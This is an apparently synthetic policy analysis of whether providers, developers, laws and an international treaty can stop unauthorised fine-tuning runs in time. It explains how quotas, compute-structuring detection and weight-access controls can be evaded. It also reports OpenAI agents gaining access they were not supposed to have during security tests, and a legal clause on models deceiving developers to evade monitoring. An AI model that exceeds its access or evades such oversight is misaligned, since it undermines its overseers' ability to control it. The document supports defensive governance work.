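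Test results can also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained a small open model five times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. After four passes through the data, the models complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests in a standard test. A pass mark between those figures would have released some of the models and blocked others. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings first produced an acceptable model and later produced one that failed.

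Testing for more kinds of harm makes wrongful blocks more likely. OpenAI sets a separate pass mark for each of its 13 safety categories. If a harmless model had an independent 1% chance of failing each category, about one harmless model in eight would fail at least one.

The categories mostly concern harmful content, such as threats and instructions for crimes. A test for such content wouldn't reveal that someone had used a stolen account or broken a contract by training the model for a forbidden business purpose.

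The company can usually decide alone to stop a job. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer poses a security risk or has broken its usage policy. The company has the right to monitor customers but no duty to do so.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company warns an organisation that repeatedly sends risky requests to GPT-5 or a later model, and cuts off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It can also block an individual user outright when a violation is clear. This procedure is for people using finished models. With a seven-day warning during fine-tuning, all but the longest RL runs would finish before the deadline.

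Stopping the chips may also leave a usable model behind. Microsoft notes that pausing a job creates a checkpoint, which the customer can use once it passes the safety evaluation. To stop an unauthorised run completely, the company has to withhold the checkpoint as well.

A provider can cut off access to a tuned model after the run only if the checkpoint hasn't left its servers. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models tuned for its serverless option, in which Microsoft runs the model for them. Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a Tinker customer who has already downloaded a tuned model, but it can't delete the customer's copy of the weights.

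An operator may not need the service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, both for tuning on Tinker and as a free download. An operator denied access to Tinker can therefore tune Inkling on other chips.

### Cloud providers

Before a run, a cloud provider can check only who the customer is and how many chips they want, because it doesn't ordinarily see the data or the model.

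Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, list the identifying details that providers can keep: names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access. However short a run is, these details can help a provider turn away people it has already banned and give investigators a name afterwards. But they don't show what a new customer intends, and a stolen account still appears under its owner's name.

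The provider can also set a quota, which limits how many chips a customer may use at once. A quota makes large runs longer:

**shortest run length = chip-hours needed ÷ chips allowed**

The billion-token run on a 70-billion-parameter model needs 337 chip-hours. It takes 40 minutes on 512 chips, but would take more than five hours under a quota of 64 chips and 21 hours under a quota of 16. The imaginary company would then usually have time to respond. A provider could apply such a quota to new customers until it had verified them.

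Quotas don't help much against small jobs. The LoRA run on 10 million tokens takes 2.2 chip-hours. With its frozen weights compressed, the model fits on one H100, so a customer limited to a single chip could finish in about two and a quarter hours, or somewhat longer if handling the compressed weights slowed the chip. The company would still be too late to stop about 43% of runs of that length.

An operator might try to avoid a quota or a legal threshold by splitting a job among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with people who divide bank transactions to keep each one below a reporting limit. They propose to detect it in four steps:

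1. Each provider compares a job's total computation, computation per second and network speed between servers with set thresholds. A job that exceeds any of the three counts as potential training.
2. Providers share information about large jobs and the customers behind them, or send it to a central body.
3. Software adds together a customer's potential training jobs that ran one after another. It also combines jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data.
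4. If the combined computation or rate is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

Splitting a job does not reduce the total computation, so the method should work if providers can link the accounts. But Seferis and Fist designed it for the largest training runs. Their example uses a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they suggest examining individual jobs above 10²⁴. The billion-token run is about 2,400 times smaller than the 10²⁴ threshold. Even Ai2's 21-day RL run would be about 12 times smaller, assuming it used H100s at 20% utilisation.

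The limit on computation per second is a little more useful. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three to four years. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives a limit of about 10¹⁸ per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. A very large fine-tuning run could exceed that within seconds, but the examples with 512 or fewer H100s would stay below it.

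Lowering the threshold on total computation to 10²⁰ operations would cover the billion-token run, but also anyone who trained on one eight-chip server for ten hours at 35% utilisation. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. That argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which many ordinary customers do.

Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs. Many smaller providers could rent out 16 chips, so a detection system for fine-tuning would have to cover far more companies. It would also have to act much faster, because most fine-tuning runs last minutes or hours, whereas Seferis and Fist count their method as a success if it forces a developer to take three years or more.

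A provider can switch off rented machines at any time, but it has to know which customer to cut off. Unless the job breaks its own rules, the provider may have to wait for a complaint from the model's owner or an order from an authority. By then the customer may have copied the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

### A developer's own cluster

A developer's own cluster already has both the weights and the chips, so the most useful control before a run is to require permission to train a particular model.

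Many researchers may have access to model weights by default, which would let them train a model without any record of it. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* estimates that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers do so on machines that can read the weights. This figure is an informed guess from 2025. Developers publish little about who must approve training jobs, so it is hard to know whether practice has changed.

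Redwood Research suggests that developers build an internal service like Tinker. The weights would stay on a separate server, and researchers would send data and commands to that server. It could record every training job and block any job without the required approval. The same restrictions would apply to AI agents that do research.

This arrangement might slow training because commands have to travel over a network, and people who study the inner workings of models would still need direct access. It is also unclear whether the server could detect every harmful job. But if only 10% of researchers kept direct access, the security team could concentrate on them.

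The developer could require a colleague's approval only for jobs that train its most capable models, since researchers can do much of their other work with small models or early checkpoints. If researchers submitted 200 such jobs a day and each approval took five minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours of staff time a day. A large developer could easily afford the roughly two full-time staff this would require.

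After a run, the developer can limit how much data leaves the cluster. Copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, but would take 14 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. Redwood Research notes that researchers often work with very large files, so file size alone might not arouse suspicion. A fixed limit would slow the copying even if nobody noticed the transfer.

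A 300-megabyte adapter would easily fit within the limit. But an adapter for a secret model is useless without the base model, so protecting the base weights largely protects the tuned version too. This does not work for an open model, because anyone can download its base weights.

Limiting what leaves the cluster does not prevent misuse inside it. Staff can end an unauthorised run with a command, but they also have to find its checkpoints and block access to them.

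### How long real responses take

There is little public information about how quickly anyone has stopped unauthorised training. The nearest evidence comes from other security incidents.

In two incidents in summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access that they were not supposed to have. Both happened during security tests, and neither was an unauthorised training run. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

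| | First incident | Second incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access began | 26 June | 8 July |
| First alert | 27 June | 19 July |
| Containment began | 5 July | 20 July |
| Total delay | 9 days | 12 days |

In the first incident, monitoring raised an alert within about a day. The staff on duty investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test, and OpenAI took the affected system offline only after another alert eight days later. In the second, detection took 11 days, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the tests on the day of the alert.

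The second incident also affected Hugging Face. The agents first entered its production systems on 11 July and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, so it must have noticed within five days.

These delays are not unusual. The security company Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders went undetected for a median of 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024.

Even the one day between the alert and containment in OpenAI's second incident is longer than the 21-hour supervised run. A delay of five days is more than twice as long as the 58-hour RL run. A company could still interrupt Ai2's 21-day run after a delay of nine to 12 days, but the operator might already have a useful checkpoint.

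An unauthorised training job might be easier to find than an intruder, because it occupies expensive chips that other people want. Published incidents also tend to be the serious ones, and companies may deal with many others quickly. But the first incident shows that an early alert isn't enough if the people who receive it don't recognise its seriousness.

Several of the controls OpenAI has introduced since then don't depend on reacting quickly. It has tightened access to weights and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest RL runs.

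### Privately owned chips

When someone runs an open model on their own chips, there is no intermediary to vet them, screen their data, watch the run or hold back the result.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off users and withdraw the model. It loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. Researchers have repeatedly reversed models' safety training at low cost, so a developer's tests of the original model are weak evidence of how later versions will behave.

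A licence can set conditions, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) does for downloaded weights and any modified version of them. The policy may give the company grounds to sue someone it can identify, but it doesn't give the company a way to halt a run.

The last dependable check is therefore the decision to publish the weights. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access, which regulators would administer. Anyone could download models of limited ability for learning. More capable research models could require registration and proof of identity. Only approved organisations could use the most capable models, which the public could not download.

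Such a system would work however short a fine-tuning run was, but it would limit the benefits of open weights, which let people use models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and examine them independently. Toh and Jain accept these benefits and would restrict only the most capable models. Their proposal can't recall weights that are already public, and it depends on developers preventing theft of the weights they keep.

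### Models that resist retraining

Developers can also try to make harmful fine-tuning slower. Seferis and Fist suggest that removing a model's safeguards should ideally cost about as much as the model's original training.

No known method comes close to ensuring that a model's safety training survives further fine-tuning. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a form of safety training meant to do this in 2024, but Seferis and Fist regard its value for the largest open models as unproven. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that the apparent strength of such defences depended heavily on the details of the test.

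Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood.

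The run-length formula gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for that much training. One H100 at 35% utilisation would need about 10 hours, and eight would need about 75 minutes. Training on one chip would have overcome earlier methods in less than an hour. The same training on a 70-billion-parameter model would take one H100 about 100 hours, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the resistance holds at that size.

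These times may understate the protection, because the test stopped at 300 million tokens and the operator would also have to collect that much specialised text. They still fall far short of Seferis and Fist's ideal, since 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used to build the models.

Filtering also protects only by keeping knowledge out of the model. It does little to stop someone changing a model's tone or its willingness to answer, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. An extra ten hours could give a provider of rented chips time to respond, but on private chips, where nobody is watching, the delay only makes the attempt more expensive.

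## Can laws and reporting duties take effect before a run ends?

Most fine-tuning runs end long before any legal deadline, and the main AI laws do not apply to most of them anyway. The main EU and US rules on training apply only when a run uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Legislators set these thresholds to target the companies building the largest models. An ordinary fine-tuning run uses thousands of times less computation than the thresholds.

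### Why legislators count computation

The EU's AI Act has the best-developed system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must document it and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. Its provider must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

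A company can estimate its training computation before it starts. The Commission accepts an estimate based on either the hardware or the model's parameters and allows an error of 30%. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, directs the officials who review the state's threshold to favour definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

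Computation is also closely tied to cost. At 35% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, or $12–24 million at the prices used earlier. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much. No developer would spend that much by accident, and students and small firms stay outside the rules without having to apply for an exemption.

Compute thresholds suited pretraining, which has usually taken most of a model's computation. A provider's own fine-tuning counts towards the same total, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pretraining as work on one model. But fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.004% of the 10²⁵ threshold.

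### Fine-tuning someone else's model

When a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission has to decide whether that company has become the provider of a new model. It says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses the rule

**computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used for the original model.**

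For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares this threshold with runs from earlier sections, assuming H100s at 20% utilisation for Ai2's run.

| Run | Total FLOP | How far below 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 million times |
| 32 billion parameters, 100,000 worked solutions | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 140,000 times |
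| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 times |
| Ai2's extended RL run, 21 days | 8 × 10²² | 200 times |

Developers would not normally use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a 70-billion-parameter model, so a fairer comparison is between fine-tuning and the original training of the same model. The number of parameters then cancels out, and the modifier crosses the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion, or 5,000 times the billion-token dataset.

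Long RL runs come closer to the European Commission's threshold. Ai2's run used about a tenth as many chip-hours as the model's pretraining, so it would still have been below the threshold if another company had done it. Cursor reportedly used more computation for RL on Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model, which would put a model like that above the threshold if someone else had built the base. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

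A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original computation uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A run like Ai2's could reach the lower figure, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Whether such a run would exceed it may depend on how much of the computation used to generate rollouts counts, because for these models the Commission includes only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights.

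The main objection to thresholds is that computation is a poor measure of what fine-tuning adds. Tang and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model much of a larger model's mathematical skill by training it on 100,000 worked solutions. Under the Commission's rules, the computation that trained the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. The computation used to generate the solutions can count, but it adds only about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

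Thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to raise the threshold or supervise many more models. Those figures leave out most fine-tuned versions. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, but Epoch AI noted that some such versions could be significant in their own right.

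Legislators know about these gaps. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The European Commission can already place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but this depends on somebody knowing that the model exists.

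### Duties before training

An EU provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold or it knows that the model will. Since companies plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model and meets the one-third test has the same duty to notify.

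The two-week deadline for notice is short enough for the runs this rule covers. A modification of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 56 days on 10,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, and three years on 512. Even if the provider decided on the modification the day training began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, six weeks of the 56-day run would remain. But the provider can train without waiting for a reply, because the notice is not a request for permission.

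The California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or RL by the developer. Their main duties apply to a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation to train a model. On the most natural reading, a customer who uses a few hundred chip-hours to adapt another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer.

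SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, which is relevant to misuse of a developer's own cluster.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a form of registration. Large frontier developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and three contacts. They renew it every two years and do not have to list individual runs, so it would not reveal an unauthorised run, though it would give officials someone to call. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does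 not apply yet in December 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Reports after something has gone wrong

Frontier developers in California have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

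The table shows how much of each of four runs would remain at each deadline if someone discovered it at its first training step. It includes the EU's two-week notification deadline for comparison, although none of these runs would require that notice.

| Deadline | 13-minute supervised run | 21-hour supervised run | 58-hour RL run | 21-day RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California and New York, imminent danger) | Finished | Finished 3 hours earlier | 34 hours left | 20 days left |
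| 72 hours (New York) | Finished | Finished 2 days earlier | Finished 14 hours earlier | 18 days left |
| 2 weeks (EU notification) | Finished | Finished 13 days earlier | Finished 12 days earlier | 7 days left |
| 15 days (California) | Finished | Finished 14 days earlier | Finished 13 days earlier | 6 days left |

Only the longest run is still going at every deadline, and even then the authority needs time to act on the report. The imaginary authority from the first section needs five days to decide and one to shut the run down. If a checkpoint becomes usable 30% of the way through the 21-day run, the operator has it after a little over six days. A report at 24 hours would lead to a shutdown on day seven, after the operator already has the usable checkpoint.

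If discovery took 11 days, the median that Mandiant found for intrusions, a report could reach New York as late as day 14 and California as late as day 26, five days after the run had ended. But a developer that wanted help could call the authorities at once.

An unauthorised run may not have to be reported. In both states, accessing or changing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or stealing them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone could steal a model and retrain it for weeks without triggering that part of the definition. A separate part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part could apply to some misuse by AI agents, but not to a human thief.

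The EU's rule is broader. The European Commission considers the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights a serious cybersecurity breach that the provider must report, even if no one is hurt. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the deadline for reporting serious incidents as "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. A prompt report could reach officials while the thief was still preparing to train.

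A report that arrives too late to stop a training run can still be useful. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's reports are meant to let governments intervene before an incident grows into a catastrophe. Most of the harm from a retrained model would come from its use, which might continue for months after training. A report on day 15 could help the authorities warn likely victims or find the operator.

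### Orders to halt or recall

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that these powers took effect on schedule, although the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

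The Commission's summary of its powers does not include an order to stop a training run. The Commission might be able to require a pause to reduce risk, but it would first have to learn about the run and establish that the operator was a provider. Someone who retrains a stolen model and keeps it private probably isn't a provider, because they have put nothing on the market. A recall also would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

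California's SB 53 gives the state no power to halt training. It has no "kill switch" requirement, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

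The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. It does not appear to have finalised the rule, so identity checks depend largely on cloud companies' own policies.

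In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Either proposal could displace some or all of the rules in California and New York. A power to block a model's release also wouldn't stop an operator who never planned to release it.

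### Does the law need to act during the run?

Defenders of these laws can reply that most law does not work by interrupting people. Police rarely arrive during a fraud, but the prospect of punishment still prevents many frauds. In its simplest form, a penalty deters someone if

**chance of being penalised × size of penalty > gain from breaking the rule.**

This formula does not include the length of the run. A 24-second run is as easy to punish as a 21-day one if enough evidence survives to identify the operator, as it often will on rented chips.

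The reply is strongest for large companies. Suppose breaking a rule would save a developer €50 million and the chance of a penalty is one in five. For the fine alone to deter it, the fine would have to exceed €250 million. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large for any company with annual turnover above about €8.3 billion. California's maximum of $1 million is far too small, though a company would also have to consider lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

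Deterrence is weaker against the people most likely to attempt an unauthorised run. None of the fines above would ordinarily apply to an employee, a thief or a customer with a stolen account. Laws against hacking and trade-secret theft do apply, however little computation these people use, and so do claims for breach of contract. But an operator who uses privately owned chips may never be identified, and one who lives abroad may be impossible to prosecute or sue. A larger fine does little to deter someone with few assets. If the retrained model helps to cause a disaster, punishing the operator does not undo the harm.

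A better way to deal with fast runs is to place standing duties on companies that can act in time. A law made years earlier could require a fine-tuning service to screen data and hold back models that fail a test, or require a developer to get a second person's approval before anyone trains its best model. These controls would work on a run of any length, and no official would have to make a decision during it.

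Existing laws impose duties that apply before a run ends on only a small group of companies. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect them from theft. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published security practices, but largely lets them choose those practices, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Their duty to describe how they secure model weights covers only unreleased weights. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act places duties on companies that rent out chips, or on fine-tuning services as such.

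Legislators can also ban a particular use without setting any threshold. Since 2 December 2026, as Mayer Brown explains, the EU has banned AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such material, and nobody may use a system to produce it. The ban covers even a model that someone adapted in ten minutes on one chip. It applies once someone markets or uses the system, so it gives investigators a reason to act after a short run that nobody noticed, but only if they learn of the later marketing or use.

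## Could an international agreement catch fine-tuning on undeclared chips?

No existing proposal could reliably catch someone fine-tuning a model on a few undeclared chips. The most detailed draft leaves small runs unrestricted and is designed to make large runs on unregistered hardware slow enough that inspectors have time to find them.

An international agreement matters most when a government itself is behind the run. No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than people would probably cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with today's methods. Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition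 of states to prevent this.

### What the draft would forbid

Fine-tuning and RL count as training under the draft, which sets three limits:

- **Above 10²² FLOP**, a developer must report the run in advance and let officials review its code and data. Inspectors from both the US and China must approve it in writing, and the coalition's technical staff can pause it later.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP**, the draft bans post-training, which means training after pretraining. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts.
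- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, it bans all training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Anyone may do smaller runs without asking. The lowest limit is 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which, including this one, limit training computation. One of the other three would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would ban it only above 10²⁷.

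MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for these numbers. The agreement limits computation because developers can estimate it before training. Limiting what models can do would be ideal, but developers find that out only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to build a dangerous model, so MIRI set the ban's threshold somewhat below the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP it estimates for DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model from 2025. The margin also allows for better training methods, which by one estimate cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year.

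The separate limit on post-training exists because companies have already published the weights of many powerful models. No treaty could stop people using these models, but Scher and colleagues think a treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

Like the European Commission's thresholds, these limits can miss small runs that add a lot of skill. MIRI acknowledges that the link between computation and ability is less certain after pretraining. Tang and colleagues' training on 100,000 worked solutions used about one-eightieth of the computation set as the draft's lowest limit. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, but teaching one model with another's worked solutions is already a familiar technique.

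### Two years, ten weeks or seven hours

To enforce its limit on computation, the draft agreement requires governments to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and to bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Smaller clusters can stay unmonitored because Scher and colleagues expect them to be too slow for a banned pretraining run.

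They assume training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips then reach the highest limit in

**10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 trillion) = 63 million seconds, or about 730 days.**

The table applies the same speed to smaller runs. The last column uses the slower speed from earlier sections, 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Run on 16 H100s | Status under the draft | At MIRI's speed | At the slower speed |
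|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens (4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) | Free | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens (about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | Free | 7 hours | 21 hours |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed beyond this | 7 days | 21 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training ban begins | 73 days | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training begins | 2 years | Nearly 6 years |

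The 730-day figure makes the draft look stricter on fine-tuning than it is. The ban on post-training starts at a tenth of the computation used for that figure, so someone could reach it in about ten weeks on a cluster that doesn't have to be registered. Ten weeks is a long time to keep a run secret, but ordinary fine-tuning never comes close to the banned amount of computation. An operator could train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 24 billion tokens before needing approval.

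Long RL runs are the fine-tuning that the agreement is most likely to affect. Ai2's 21-day run used roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed approval but been just below the threshold for the ban. On 16 chips, its 113,000 chip-hours would take about 294 days. That is far longer than the same computation would take at MIRI's speed, because RL uses chips less efficiently.

The original draft measured clusters only by their computing speed, so an operator might have spread a very large run across many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the largest unregistered cluster falls from 16 H200s to nine. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly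 doubles the cost of spreading a run across small clusters and forces the operator to use five times as many of them.

The memory rule also affects some fine-tuning. An unregistered cluster can still have enough memory to fully fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, but not a trillion-parameter one. Even LoRA on the larger model would exceed the limit if the frozen weights took two bytes each.

### What a larger hidden cluster could do

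A government that breaks the agreement could use more than 16 chips. This table shows how quickly larger clusters would reach each limit at MIRI's speed, assuming utilisation stays the same. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect officials to have registered clusters of that size, counting from the day the agreement takes effect.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
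|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |

The registration dates closely follow the times in the 10²⁴ column, so officials would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could complete a banned pretraining run. That would be much too late for banned fine-tuning. A cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the post-training limit in 28 hours, more than a week before its expected registration. The draft formally gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest.

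Once the agreement is running, the inspection procedure determines how quickly inspectors can reach a suspected site. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government can request a challenge inspection. The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. This takes about six days even if the coalition's leaders decide immediately. A government with good evidence could skip the request for an explanation. A hidden cluster of about 200 H100s could complete 10²³ FLOP in six days.

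Every challenge inspection needs the agreement of both the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. No country has to accept more than 20 a year. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving a site while they wait for access, but that would not stop someone from sending the weights out over a network.

An inspection that comes too late to stop a run can still lead to punishment. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action against a facility developing superintelligence. That threat may deter a government from a large project, but it is much less credible as a response to a fine-tuning run that has already finished.

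### Evidence left on the chips

Shavit's proposal to log snapshots of the weights would make late inspections more useful, because inspectors could reconstruct what a chip had been doing. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
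2. Inspectors pick some of the owner's chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
3. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching copy and a record of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
4. Inspectors re-run parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the record really leads to those weights. If it does, it also shows how much computation the run used and on what data.

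The fourth step is still a research problem, since nobody has a method proven to expose every forged record. Shavit hopes that uncertainty about the inspectors' choice of tests will discourage forgery.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on many of them. Shavit calculates how many they need to examine in each inspection period:

**s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)**

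**q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))**

Here *s* is the number of chips to inspect, *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, and *T_m* is the length of the inspection period in days. The run uses *H* FLOP and lasts *T* days. The owner has *C* chips, each with a capacity of *a* FLOP per day and saving an average of *f* snapshots per day. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is *q*. Its first part is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs, and its second is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot during the inspection period.

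At the speed Shavit assumes, a run the size of GPT-3's training (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) would take ten H100s a year. If each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days and inspectors visit every 30 days, a chip has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot between visits. If the owner has 1,000 chips, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run, q, is about 0.0095. Inspectors would then need to check about 20 chips per visit, or 243 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run within the year.

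This calculation is designed for finding a violation within 30 days of the run's end. Snapshots from before the run passes the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the limit. Inspectors who want to intervene earlier could start investigating when a run has used a fraction of the limit, and check a few chips continuously. That could work against a year-long run, but a 21-day run could start and finish between two monthly visits.

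Short runs may leave no evidence at all. The expected number of snapshots is the number of chip-days multiplied by f, however the operator divides the work among chips. At one snapshot every ten days:

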